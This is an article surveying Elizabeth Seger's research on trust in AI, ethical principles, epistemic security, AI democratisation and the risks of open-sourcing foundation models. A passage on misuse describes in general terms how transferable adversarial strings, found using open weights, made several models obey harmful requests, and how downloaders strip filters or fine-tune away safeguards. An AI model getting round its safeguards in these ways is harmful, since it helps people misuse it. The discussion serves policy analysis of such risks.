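# Elizabeth Seger: career and research from Cambridge philosophy of science to AI policy

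## Studies at Cambridge and doctoral research on trust in AI, 2017 to 2022

Elizabeth Seger researches the policy and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She took her first degree at the University of California, Los Angeles, then a master's degree and a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at the University of Cambridge. In 2020, while still a doctoral student, she led a project on epistemic security, a society's ability to protect how people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. She then worked as a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at that time in Oxford, on open-source AI and the meaning of "AI democratisation". By February 2024 she had moved to Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, where she became Director of Digital Policy. She is now a Senior Policy Advisor at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change and, according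 to the OECD's profile *Elizabeth Seger*, leads the institute's work on global AI governance.

### Evidence for rare disasters

Seger earned a BSc in Human Biology and Society at UCLA, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which she later worked with. The podcast Futurized describes her degree as a BSc in Bioethics. Both may refer to the same degree, with a specialism. At Cambridge she joined the Department of History and Philosophy of Science, which studies, among other things, how the sciences reach their claims and what justifies believing them.

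Her MPhil dissertation, from 2017-18, is titled *Evidence for Existential Risk*. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The Cambridge department's index, *MPhil in History and Philosophy of Science and Medicine Dissertations*, also gives a subtitle about choosing evidence to analyse risks that are uncertain, improbable and very large in their effects. The department's Whipple Library keeps a paper copy.

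Insurers can price the risk of car accidents by counting past ones, but that method fails for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose the chance of some disaster is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 a year. The probability of going 75 years without it is about 93 per cent at the higher rate and about 99 per cent at the lower, so 75 years without the disaster would barely help analysts tell which rate is correct, even though one is ten times the other. They have to rely instead on expert judgement, theoretical models and reports of near misses, and readers cannot test the resulting estimates against past outcomes.

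### Trusting a doctor and relying on a machine

Philosophers call that reader's position epistemic dependence, which means relying on another person or system for beliefs that one cannot check oneself. It is common, and John Hardwig, who wrote an influential paper on it in 1985, pointed out that scientists depend on others in this way too, since each builds on results that only someone else is competent to judge.

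A patient can reasonably believe her cardiologist's diagnosis of a narrowed artery even if she cannot read the scan herself, because she has evidence about the doctor. The doctor has a licence and a track record, a second cardiologist could check the scan, and a hospital or court could hold the doctor accountable for a careless reading.

Relying on something, such as a hospital lift, requires only the expectation that it will work. Trust, as many philosophers use the word, requires more. A patient who trusts her doctor also expects the doctor to treat her interests as a reason to take care, and to answer for any failure to do so. A doctor who never looked at her scan has wronged her, whereas a lift that breaks down is only bad luck.

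Now suppose a diagnostic AI system reads the scan. The patient is just as dependent as before. She can ask how often the system errs and whether a regulator has approved it, and good answers would justify relying on it. The system has no concern for her and cannot answer for a mistake, but its developers and the hospital that bought it can answer for one, which suggests that she might properly place her trust in them. But with many neural networks, even the developers cannot say what in the scan produced the diagnosis, whereas the cardiologist could have explained her reasons to a colleague.

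Philosophers still disagree about how serious this is. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argued that essentially opaque AI leaves a gap in the prevailing account of trust within research teams. On that account, scientists who depend on work they cannot check must trust one another, and such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. A reply, *Of opaque oracles*, offers AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample, arguing that scientists can depend on such a system without trusting it. The disagreement depends largely on whether a good track record is enough to justify relying on a system. Biologists can compare predicted shapes with shapes measured in the laboratory. It is harder for a patient to judge whether a system will work for her, because one with an excellent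 average may do badly on people unlike those in its test data, and she may not know whether she is one of them.

Seger had begun work on a related question some years before that exchange. According to CSER, her doctorate investigated what could ground trust between users and AI systems, using the trust lay people place in human experts as an analogy. It concerned AI applications in health care, according to the Tony Blair Institute's profile *Elizabeth Seger*. Medical ethicists were discussing the subject in the same period. *Before and beyond trust* (2021), for example, dealt with reliance in medical AI.

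The comparison is promising because lay people already have ways of judging experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Some of these have clear counterparts for software. A test on past cases resembles a doctor's record, and a regulator's approval partly serves as a licence. Others transfer badly. A second opinion is useful when the second doctor reasons independently, but two AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake for the same reason. A software product also has no counterpart to a doctor's conscience, except perhaps in the people who made it.

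There is no detailed record of how Seger herself resolved the comparison. Only short descriptions of the thesis are available, and none gives its title, date, supervisor or argument. She does not appear in *PhD Theses*, an incomplete index from her department at Cambridge, or in the department's list of doctoral alumni, both of which stop at 2022. Web searches also found no record of the thesis in Apollo, the university's online repository. The department lists her as a PhD student in its annual reports for 2018-19 and 2021-22 and in the *History and Philosophy of Science Annual Report for 2022-23*, but these lists do not show when students took their degrees. A 2023 speaker's biography, Battle of Ideas' *Dr Elizabeth Seger*, already gives her the title "Dr".

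During the doctorate she also worked as a research assistant at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that studies AI and its consequences. CSER lists her as a co-author of *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and many colleagues, including Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, but doesn't specify which part she wrote. The report's subtitle refers to mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims, which approaches trust from the developer's side. If a company says that its system is safe or protects personal data, outsiders need a way to check, such as an independent audit. The public would then depend on the auditor, but an auditor with access and expertise can check things that a customer cannot.

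### The defence of principlism

Developers also seek trust by publishing lists of ethical principles. Seger defended a version of principlism, the approach to ethics that guides conduct by a short list of high-level principles, in her short commentary *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2022). She cites estimates of at least 70 such lists for AI from governments, companies and independent initiatives.

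Critics had accused many of the companies of ethics washing, in which a company announces principles and gains an unearned reputation for trustworthiness without changing how it builds its products. Legislators may then see less need for binding rules. *Ethics as attention to context* explains that industry has a reason to like guidelines, since they leave companies more room than hard legal limits would. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* reports Thilo Hagendorff's related complaint that the principles are weak because no law can enforce them.

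Seger takes the charge seriously and draws her answer from medicine. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles for biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. It is not clear why anyone needs to state the principle of nonmaleficence. Every doctor already knows that it is wrong to injure a patient on purpose, and the principle does not settle whether helping a dying patient to end her life counts as harm.

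Principles are usually explained as a starting point for writing rules. Seger calls this the "start-point" function and agrees that it is limited. Somebody has to define each principle, find the situations where it matters, study how the problem arises in practice, write guidance for each situation and arrange enforcement. Each step invites dispute, which makes people reluctant to take the next.

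Brent Mittelstadt had argued in 2019 that AI development lacks the conditions that allow medicine to turn general principles into specific requirements. Doctors share the goal of treating disease and relieving suffering, their activities fall within a fairly well-defined range, and established bodies such as review boards help them put principles into practice. AI developers lack such institutions, and their goals vary because they build products for hospitals, criminal courts, banks and armed forces. Mittelstadt concluded that AI governance should depend mainly on explicit requirements such as auditing and record-keeping.

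Seger replies that he and other critics have overlooked another function of principles, which she calls "cultural influence". Part of this influence comes through vocabulary. Developers who think mainly about efficiency will probably approach a diagnostic system differently from developers who have inclusivity and explainability in mind. She argues that the number of principles and the precision of their definitions matter little for this purpose, as long as people keep discussing them.

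Seger makes a stronger claim, that principles can shape a profession's norms. Beauchamp and Childress wrote after a series of abuses that included the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Once Beauchamp and Childress had restated nonmaleficence as a central commitment of medicine, Seger says, a doctor who disregarded it risked ridicule and rejection by the profession. A new principle can also start to change a culture, as respect for patients' autonomy did when medical attitudes were closer to "doctor knows best". Seger thinks that principles such as fairness and transparency could begin a similar change in Silicon Valley, where the culture prizes efficiency, optimisation and scale.

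Seger argues that culture matters partly because rules don't cover every situation. Emergency medical staff, for instance, may lack the time or guidance to look up the right procedure, and general values then help them decide. Culture also affects motivation, she says, because checklists and impact statements make extra work, and people who see no point in them come to resent them. She compares two doctors who must both obtain informed consent. One believes in patient autonomy and makes sure the patient understands her options, while the other still thinks doctors know best and grudgingly does the minimum.

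Seger therefore wants a "dual approach", in which law sets minimum standards and guards against ethics washing, while principles help to form a professional culture that takes the law seriously. Enforceable rules in turn help to change norms. She wants practitioners to take part in designing and enforcing the rules, and she does not think a company can change its culture just by displaying a list of principles.

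This is a good answer to the objection that a principle is useless until someone turns it into a rule. It is a weaker answer to Mittelstadt's point about institutions, because the cultural mechanism seems to need institutions too. Rejection by the medical profession is a serious threat to doctors, who must meet entry requirements and cannot practise without a licence, whereas a software developer whom colleagues regard as careless can usually find another employer. *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* records a different reply to Mittelstadt, that Beauchamp and Childress derived their principles from common morality, so the principles apply to engineers as well. Even if that is right, it shows only that the principles' content carries over to engineering.

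Seger's own description of Silicon Valley is probably her best evidence against the objection. If developers already share a culture of efficiency and scale, they acquired it without a licensing body, so norms can spread among them by other means. But employers reward efficiency and scale, and norms that slow a product down would have to spread despite that pressure. This is one reason her argument depends so heavily on the regulatory half of the dual approach.

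The medical precedent is also less clear than the commentary suggests. American courts were strengthening patients' right to informed consent in the early 1970s, and Congress passed a law on the protection of research subjects in 1974, several years before Beauchamp and Childress published their book. Those legal changes may explain much of the decline of "doctor knows best". This is compatible with Seger's expectation that rules and norms will reinforce each other, but it leaves open how much the principles contributed.

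Using principles to fill gaps in the rules raises a further problem. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected in 1990 that the four biomedical principles amount to a checklist of issues and do not really guide action. As *AI Ethics beyond Principles* explains, part of the complaint is that the principles have no systematic relation to one another, so they cannot settle a case in which two of them conflict. This matters little if the principles are meant to give developers a shared vocabulary, but it matters a great deal to an emergency doctor whose patient refuses a life-saving treatment, because respecting the patient's autonomy then conflicts with beneficence.

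Researchers could test Seger's claim about motivation more easily than the rest of her argument. They could put two groups of developers under the same audit requirement, involve only one group in discussing the principles behind it, and compare how thoroughly each complied. Her commentary offers no such evidence about AI developers, and its argument about them rests on the analogy with medicine.

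## The epistemic security project with the Alan Turing Institute, 2020

On 14 October 2020, while Seger was still a doctoral student, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, published a 112-page report with her as first author. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines how a democracy can keep its ability to make well-informed decisions and act on them quickly in a crisis. Her thesis was about users' trust in AI systems, while the report concerned entire populations, whose members must act together even though they depend on sources they cannot check.

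Three organisations collaborated on the report: CSER, the Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence. Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at CSER. Mark Briers led the Turing Institute's defence and security programme, and Gavin Pearson worked at Dstl. The sixth author was Helena Bacon. Neither CSER's page for the report nor Cambridge's repository gives her institution at the time.

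The project followed a series of workshops whose participants included Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Members of the group had also discussed some of the ideas with GovAI, where Seger later worked. According to *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations, the first scenario work dates from 2018. By the time the report came out, the Covid-19 pandemic had become an obvious example of its subject. Seger discussed online misinformation and the response to the pandemic in a December 2020 interview, which The Turing Podcast released as *Tackling the Infodemic* (2021).

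### Why CSER studied misinformation

CSER, founded in 2012, studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. False rumours matter to this work because most ways of surviving a catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered virus, require large numbers of people to accept that the danger is real and act on it. Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already helped to write *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*. Beard and Hobson (2024) explain in *An Anthology of Global Risk* that the paper focuses on weaknesses common to many disasters, such as fragile means of limiting the damage, rather than on individual disasters. A public that cannot agree on whether there is an emergency is a weakness of this kind.

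A minority refusing vaccination can be enough to defeat a vaccination campaign. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine prevents 90 per cent of infections. Cases fall once two-thirds of people are immune, which requires vaccinating about 74 per cent of the population if nobody is immune from an earlier infection. If slightly more than a quarter refuse, the outbreak can keep growing, and some vaccinated people will catch the disease too.

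Seger later made a more general case for prioritizing epistemic security in research on global catastrophic risk (GCR). In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023), she argues that societies need increasing levels of epistemic security to handle their crises. She does not claim that epistemic security is in an especially dire state or that threats to it will get much worse. A council that wants residents to boil their tap water for a few days needs less public trust than a government that wants a whole country to stay at home for months. If crises increasingly resemble the second case, a society could fall short even if it got no worse at handling information. Testing this would require measuring both the level of epistemic security a society has and the level it needs, and researchers have no agreed measure of either.

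### A definition based on processes

Under the report's full definition, an epistemically secure society reliably averts threats to how people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. In an epidemic, for example, laboratories produce test results, journalists and officials distribute them, and the public comes across the reports and decides whether to believe them. A failure at any of these stages can leave people badly informed.

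A society can be epistemically secure even when many falsehoods circulate, provided that people can recognise them. The mere possibility of forgery can also do harm, for example by keeping people from acting on true claims. In her December 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger imagines someone who receives a text message warning of a nuclear strike on the nearest city and has no way of knowing whether it is fake. Even if the warning is genuine, the recipient may not take shelter. Seger also mentions a coup in Gabon whose supporters justified it partly by alleging that a video was fake.

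The definition still requires someone to judge which information is reliable, but the judgement depends on how a claim was produced and checked rather than on whether it turns out to be true. A careful weather forecast is reliable even on a day it turns out wrong, and an unchecked rumour doesn't become reliable because it happens to be true.

### Four pressures on public knowledge

The report identifies four main trends, the first of which is competition for attention. Complaints about having too much to read are old. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by one of the report's authors, quotes the Dominican scholar Vincent of Beauvais, who lamented "the multitude of books" in 1255. The internet has added an enormous amount of material that is easy to find but hard to verify. Governments, journalists and campaigners compete for readers' limited time, and appeals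 to emotion or existing beliefs often win. A health agency may therefore have to choose between a cautious headline that few people read and a frightening one that overstates the evidence.

People who are short of time also tend to listen to people like themselves, and social media makes those people easy to find. The second trend is the growth of insular communities that reject information challenging their views. Their members may reason well from what they have seen and still reach a bad conclusion, because they have seen so little contrary evidence. Strong loyalty to the group then pushes it further from other groups.

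The third trend is that false information has become easier to spread, both for people who mean harm and for people who don't. The report calls the first group "adversaries" and the second "blunderers". A campaign team that fabricates incriminating footage of a rival candidate is an adversary. The Star's example of a blunderer is a vaccine researcher, worried about side effects, who makes a slightly alarmist remark in an interview that social media users then turn into a campaign against vaccination. The distinction matters for policy because the threat of punishment may deter the campaign team but would do little about an honest mistake, except perhaps make researchers reluctant to give interviews.

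Finally, it has become harder to judge sources. People who cannot check a claim rely on indirect signs, such as how many others believe it, whether their friends do, and whether the speaker sounds sincere. Seger points out that these shortcuts usually work well but are easy to exploit. Automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular, and synthetic audio or video can make someone the audience trusts appear to say something false. Her doctorate dealt with a similar problem, but here the technology interferes with people's judgement of one another.

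### The workshops and the pandemic scenario

The group developed its analysis in workshops. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, staff from CSER and Dstl organised the workshops, and the participants were professionals with an interest in misinformation, information technology or crisis response. The organisers and participants together wrote six scenarios: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake news campaign, an economic collapse, a xenophobic campaign of ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction.

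For each scenario, participants listed the people and organisations involved, looked for weak points in the flow of information, and mapped who could influence whom. The map of the health crisis showed adversaries in red, groups trying to contain the crisis in blue, the general public and other affected groups in green, and possible interventions in yellow. They also practised red-teaming, which means looking for weaknesses by planning as an adversary would.

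The health scenario is a pandemic in which people speculate about the disease's origin and disinformation spreads, putting health services under greater strain. In an invented example of how such a map works, a new respiratory disease appears in a port city, and for two weeks scientists cannot say where it came from. A hostile state (red) uses false accounts to spread a story that a local vaccine factory released it. A well-known doctor repeats the story in good faith as something worth investigating. The health ministry (blue) has little evidence and says nothing, so residents (green) hear mainly the state's story, from the false accounts and the doctor. When the ministry asks people to isolate and offers a vaccine, many refuse because they blame vaccines for the outbreak. Infections rise and hospitals postpone other treatment. The hostile state uses its false accounts to present the crowded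 wards as proof that the ministry has lost control, and more people ignore the ministry's next announcement.

The participants would next add the yellow interventions. Analysts could watch for coordinated accounts in the first days, and the ministry could arrange in advance for independent scientists to explain what is still unknown. It could also ask platforms to delete the factory story, but residents might take the deletions as evidence of a cover-up. CSER lists the muzzling of important information sources, alongside misinformation, among the things that damaged trust in health authorities during Covid-19. Tracing an intervention through the map may reveal such side effects before anyone tries it in a real emergency.

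Beard and Hobson explain that exercises of this kind explore a wide range of possible futures rather than forecast the most likely one. They can uncover a route to disaster that planners had missed, or show that two agencies have no agreed way of contacting each other. However, they cannot measure how likely the disaster is or how much each cause would contribute. An arrow from "rumour" to "crowded hospital" doesn't show how many extra patients to expect, and misinformation is not the only reason people ignore advice to isolate, since some cannot afford to miss work. Participants who specialise in misinformation may overstate its role.

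Seger later made a stronger claim for the method in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), written after she had run a similar exercise at Demos. She calls such approaches "predictive" and says they anticipated communication failures during Covid-19 and dynamics resembling the 2024 riots that followed false stories about a killer's identity in Southport, England. The resemblance to Covid-19 is real, but it is modest evidence of predictive power, because epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years and rumours had already hampered the response to Ebola in West Africa. A group that writes six broad scenarios also has a good chance of seeing something like one of them happen. To show that the method predicts, the organisers would have to write down specific expectations in advance and count the failures as well as the successes.

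### Seven recommendations

The report's recommendations identify where more research and money would probably help, and most do not propose particular laws. The first is to strengthen deterrents against spreading false or unsupported information. CSER's examples are penalties for people who knowingly spread falsehoods and fines for information organisations that neglect minimum fact-checking. The second is to help the public identify trustworthy sources, perhaps by certifying organisations that do all they practicably can to distribute true and well-founded information.

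A third recommendation is to "signal boost" reliable information that people need for a decision, using methods that favour it over unreliable information. The group looked to scientific replication, journalistic fact-checking and legal standards of evidence, which a well-supported claim can satisfy more easily than an invented one. Paying for advertising would not qualify, because an adversary can buy advertisements too.

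The other four concern preparation. Governments should monitor information systems to detect hostile activity early, and learn to use systems maps and red-teaming. They should form working relationships with experts before a crisis begins, and fund research groups that bring together people from different professions, such as journalists and psychologists. The group warned against treating the threats as separate problems with a fix for each, because a remedy for one can make another worse. CSER also conceded that the report was unlikely to come close to a solution for the flood of misinformation that had slowed the response to Covid-19.

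### Paternalism and state control of speech

Describing public knowledge as a matter of security has a political downside. Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. A government that sees false beliefs about a vaccine as a security threat may feel entitled to treat the people who express them as it treats other threats. Seger discussed possible harms of securitising knowledge in Undheim's podcast episode *Epistemic Security* (2024).

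Andrew Buzzell examined the problem at length in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (2023), his doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto. He uses "cognitive security" to mean the extension of national security interests to the information environment, especially digital media. In his abstract and introduction, he discusses the policy of democratic states in general and does not mention the 2020 report, but the objections he considers also apply to the report.

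One of them is paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good without their consent. Epistemic paternalism is interfering with the information people receive in order to improve their beliefs. Courts practise it when they keep prejudicial evidence from a jury. Some philosophers object to governments or companies managing the public's information in a similar way, because adults are entitled to weigh evidence for themselves. Buzzell largely rejects this as an objection to defensive measures in general. The vaccination example suggests one limit to the objection, because a person's refusal also affects others, and protecting them is not paternalism.

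The risk of state control of speech is harder to dismiss. Buzzell observes that liberal democracies allow free inquiry partly because nobody knows in advance which views are correct. Hostile campaigns exploit that openness by encouraging distrust that often looks like legitimate scepticism, so a government that suppresses the distrust may also suppress the scepticism. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading false rumours after he warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness that turned out to be Covid-19. Courts in a democracy would have protected him better, and the penalty that CSER suggests would apply only to people who knowingly spread falsehoods. But officials would still be deciding what is false at the start of an emergency, when they know least.

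Buzzell proposes an alternative based on environmental policy. People depend on a shared information environment much as they depend on clean water, so policymakers should identify what keeps it healthy and deal with the causes of its pollution. He prefers this to filtering and removing disinformation after it appears, even where his approach involves more substantial interference. If a town's only newspaper closed, for example, a security service looking for hostile activity might find none, whereas an ecological survey would count the loss as damage.

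The report is closer to this view than its title suggests. It covers a society's internal weaknesses as well as its enemies, and its emphasis on mapping whole systems fits Buzzell's interest in root causes. It also argues that diverse communities should help decide what counts as reliable and relevant information, which partly answers the worry about state control. The proposed certificate would depend on how carefully an organisation works, so officials would not have to rule on each article it publishes.

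That answer works better for the certificates than for the penalties, which require someone to rule on individual claims. The recommendation to raise the cost of spreading false information covers, in the report's wording, blunderers as well as adversaries, so it includes people who are honestly mistaken. Even certification could give a government influence over the press if ministers chose the certifiers. CSER's summary does not specify who would choose them or how a rejected newspaper could appeal.

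## Research on open-source AI and democratisation at GovAI, up to early 2024

By January 2023 Seger was working on who should have access to powerful AI models, a question that grew out of her work on epistemic security. In *OpenAI, LLMs, Influence Operations & Epistemic Security*, a review for CSER dated 17 January, she and her colleagues discussed how propagandists could use large language models. Developers can make such misuse harder by limiting access, but she and her colleagues acknowledged the worry that limits stifle innovation and leave important decisions to a few technology leaders. The review describes Seger as a GovAI researcher, so she had joined by then, although her published profiles give no starting date.

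GovAI is a non-profit organisation that researches AI policy, advises governments and companies, and trains people for careers in the field. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, it has done this work since 2016 and separated from the University of Oxford in 2021. It spent $3.9 million in 2023, and its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. Seger was a Research Scholar at GovAI, a visiting post that normally lasts a year. Battle of Ideas lists three research streams that she led: AI democratisation, epistemic security and the sharing of foundation models. She finished her doctorate in 2022, according to Daniel Filan (2023), who interviewed her for his AI X-risk Research Podcast the week before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

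### Four meanings of "AI democratisation"

Several technology companies were then announcing that they had "democratised" AI. Some meant that more people could use their products, and others meant that anyone could download their model. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger and four co-authors set out to explain what people meant by the phrase. The co-authors were Aviv Ovadya, who helps AI companies run democratic processes; Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about AI; Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director; and Allan Dafoe, its founder.

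They distinguish four aims. Democratising the use of AI means enabling more people to use and benefit from it, for instance by making a system cheaper or easier to operate. Democratising its development means helping more people contribute to designing and building AI systems. Democratising profits means spreading the profits of the companies that control the technology more widely, through taxes or a "windfall clause", in which a company promises to give away part of any profits that amount to a substantial share of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including how companies develop it and how governments regulate it.

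In her blog post *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, drafted before the paper, Seger wrote about "benefits" rather than "profits". She told Filan that "benefits" overlapped too much with the other aims, since people also benefit from using and developing AI. Filan illustrated the difference with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that cost about $100 a year. If everyone bought it and found it useful, the benefits would be widespread, but one company would get all the profits.

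Stability AI's 2022 release of Stable Diffusion is a useful test of the distinctions. The model generates images from written descriptions, and the company let anyone download it. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said he trusted the community more than "a centralized, unelected entity".

The release did a lot to democratise use of the model, because anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free, although people without technical skills still needed somebody to build a simple interface. It did even more to democratise development, because programmers could study the model and adapt it to their own purposes. They still could not easily train a rival from scratch, which takes far more computing power and data than adapting an existing model.

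The release of Stable Diffusion had a mixed effect on how widely profits were shared. Businesses could earn money with the model without paying Stability AI, and competitors could build on it. But Stability AI could also put outsiders' improvements into its own products, and artists whose pictures had helped to train the model received nothing from the release.

The open release did least to democratise governance. Stability AI alone decided to release the model, and people who might appear in its images, or lose work because of it, had no say. Programmers gained influence over their own versions, but the wider public did not. As an example of public influence, Seger cites a statement by Anna Eshoo, then a member of the US Congress from California, about racial bias in the model's images, particularly those of Asian women. Seger thinks the statement affected later decisions by AI companies,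 such as adding safety filters. If so, the public's influence came through an elected representative, and Eshoo could have made the same complaint about a model that Stability AI had kept on its own servers.

The aims can also conflict. A citizens' assembly might study a new model and decide that nobody should release it, which would democratise governance while restricting development. Voters might also reject a tax meant to spread AI companies' profits. But wider use can help governance. Seger said ChatGPT had given many people a better idea of what AI could do, which they need to form opinions about regulating it.

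Seger's broader complaint was that "democratisation" sounds good whatever it refers to. Giving more people access to a dangerous system may put more people at risk, so she suggested that companies should say "make the system more accessible" when that is all they mean. Filan objected that people often value democratisation because they care about equality, which is different from democratic decision-making, and that a majority can vote away a minority's rights. He asked why wider access should get its value from democratic governance. Seger was not sure that the paper made such a strong claim. She said the important thing was how well a decision served the people it affected, and that democratic processes were one way to find that out.

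Filan also asked her about the objections in Johannes Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). Himmelreich argues that democratic control should apply to institutions rather than technologies. If the police misuse facial recognition, for example, citizens should hold the police to account. He adds that many of these institutions are already democratic, that public participation requires a lot of resources, and that several democratic bodies trying to control the same decision could interfere with one another.

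Seger accepted much of this. She did not want the public to vote on technical tests that even experts struggle to design, and thought participation was better suited to questions about values, such as how much risk is acceptable. She also agreed that police forces should answer for how they use AI, but classed this as democratising AI governance, so part of the dispute is about terminology. This classification does not address the problem of overlapping authority. If a company's citizens' assembly approved a model that an elected government wanted to restrict, the company would have a democratic argument for resisting the government.

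Later work supports the paper's complaint about vagueness. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how researchers in language processing and machine learning use the word. Of the papers with democratisation as an explicit theme, 59 per cent did not explain what would bring it about and 75 per cent did not state its goal. The stated goals were mainly wider access or use. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues went further than Seger's paper, arguing that democratising AI effectively requires democratic governance. They proposed a series of "democracy levels" for judging an organisation's progress.

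### What an open-source release makes available

In September 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report of about 60 pages that was Seger's largest project at GovAI. It asked whether developers should continue to release models openly as the models become more powerful. The 22 authors included Noemi Dreksler and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, the economist Anton Korinek, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had also worked on the 2020 report. The report includes a note that not every author endorses every claim, and Seger told Filan that this applied to her too.

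A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The report concerns "highly capable" ones, which perform a wide range of cognitive tasks, often as well as people or better. It avoids the common term "frontier model" because the frontier moves, and a model that could help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after better models overtake it.

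Seger and her co-authors use "open-sourcing" to mean making a model's architecture and weights freely available for anyone to use, study and modify. The architecture is the code that defines the model's structure, and the weights are the numerical values it acquires in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. With both, a programmer needs only some fairly simple extra code to run the model. Releasing the weights gives away the result of training, which is the most expensive step. Seger and her co-authors estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, whereas anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

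This definition is looser than the traditional definition of open-source software, which also requires a licence that lets anyone use the program for any purpose. Meta's licence for Llama 2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and the Open Source Initiative criticised Meta for calling the model open source. Seger and her co-authors set licences aside because they were concerned with dangerous misuse, and a licence would not stop someone planning a serious crime.

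### The benefits and the risks

The case for open-sourcing AI starts from the success of open-source software. Volunteers have helped build the Linux operating system, find its faults and make it a serious competitor to commercial products. Releasing an AI model similarly lets outsiders examine it for bias and safety problems, adapt it to new uses, and reduce their dependence on a few large companies.

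Seger and colleagues accept these benefits but expect some of them to shrink as models grow. Outsiders can contribute most by finding new applications and less by advancing the most powerful models, since training one cost between $10 million and $100 million at the time. Safety researchers can test a model's answers without its weights, but those who study its internal workings need nearly full access. Seger and colleagues thought that research on internal workings was not yet advanced enough to gain much from the largest models. Filan partly disagreed, because researchers who want to know how models change as they grow need large ones.

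The main risk is misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and ban people who abuse it, but someone who has downloaded the model can remove the filters. Users could disable Stable Diffusion's filters by deleting one line of code. They can also fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) to restore dangerous abilities that the developer had suppressed or to add new ones.

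Open models can even be used to find weaknesses in closed ones. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna-7B, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public.

Supporters of open release answer that it helps defenders too. Seger and her co-authors draw on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on whether publishing a technology helps attackers more than defenders. Openness often favours defenders of ordinary software, because a developer can usually fix a flaw in a web browser, for example, and send out an automatic update. If a language model can be tricked into explaining how to make a poison, its developer may not know what in the weights is responsible, and a fix may block only some versions of the request. Seger and her co-authors therefore tentatively conclude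 that the balance will shift towards attackers as models become more capable.

Filan complicated the comparison with the case of KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. Researchers had found strange but effective ways to beat it. KataGo's developers tried to fix the weaknesses, and the researchers tested the fixes and published the results. Supporters of openness hope for this kind of cooperation, but the researchers' method only required playing the program many times, so in principle it would also have worked on a closed system. Seger took the case as evidence that outsiders can do valuable safety work without the weights. It also suggests that keeping the weights private offers less protection than one might expect.

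Releasing a model is also irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers can change the model for every user at once. It cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and those people may not want a safer version. Unlike ordinary software updates, which usually make a program work better, a safety update often stops a model from doing something it could do before, so the people most likely to misuse the model have the least reason to install the update.

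### A conditional conclusion

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* concludes that some highly capable models of the near future may carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of open-sourcing them, in which case developers should not do so, "at least not initially". These risks include help with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The paper allows that such a model might become safe to release later, once society has better defences.

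The report says open-sourcing has brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI so far, and a footnote adds that the report does not claim existing models are already too risky. Seger told Filan that it was "not an anti-open source paper". She said that in workshops even people with sharply opposed views could usually agree that some model might one day be too dangerous to release. That agreement does not settle which model would be too dangerous or who should decide, so most of the dispute remains.

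The authors were less clear about timing. In a footnote, they called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could make some extreme risks real, but declined to predict how risky that generation would be. The two statements are consistent if the first is a planning assumption, but a reader in government could easily have taken it for a forecast.

Filan suggested that a model too dangerous to give to everyone may be too dangerous for anyone to have. Seger replied that an internationally coordinated pause in development was unlikely, and that people would be safer if the most dangerous systems did not spread. Her answer relies on developers keeping the weights secure, but the report predicted frequent leaks. It described how the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model became public a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers.

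### Other ways to obtain the benefits

Much of the report discusses ways to get the benefits of open-sourcing without releasing the weights to everyone. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, let people send requests to it through an API, and give approved researchers deeper access than ordinary customers. It can also let vetted researchers download the model.

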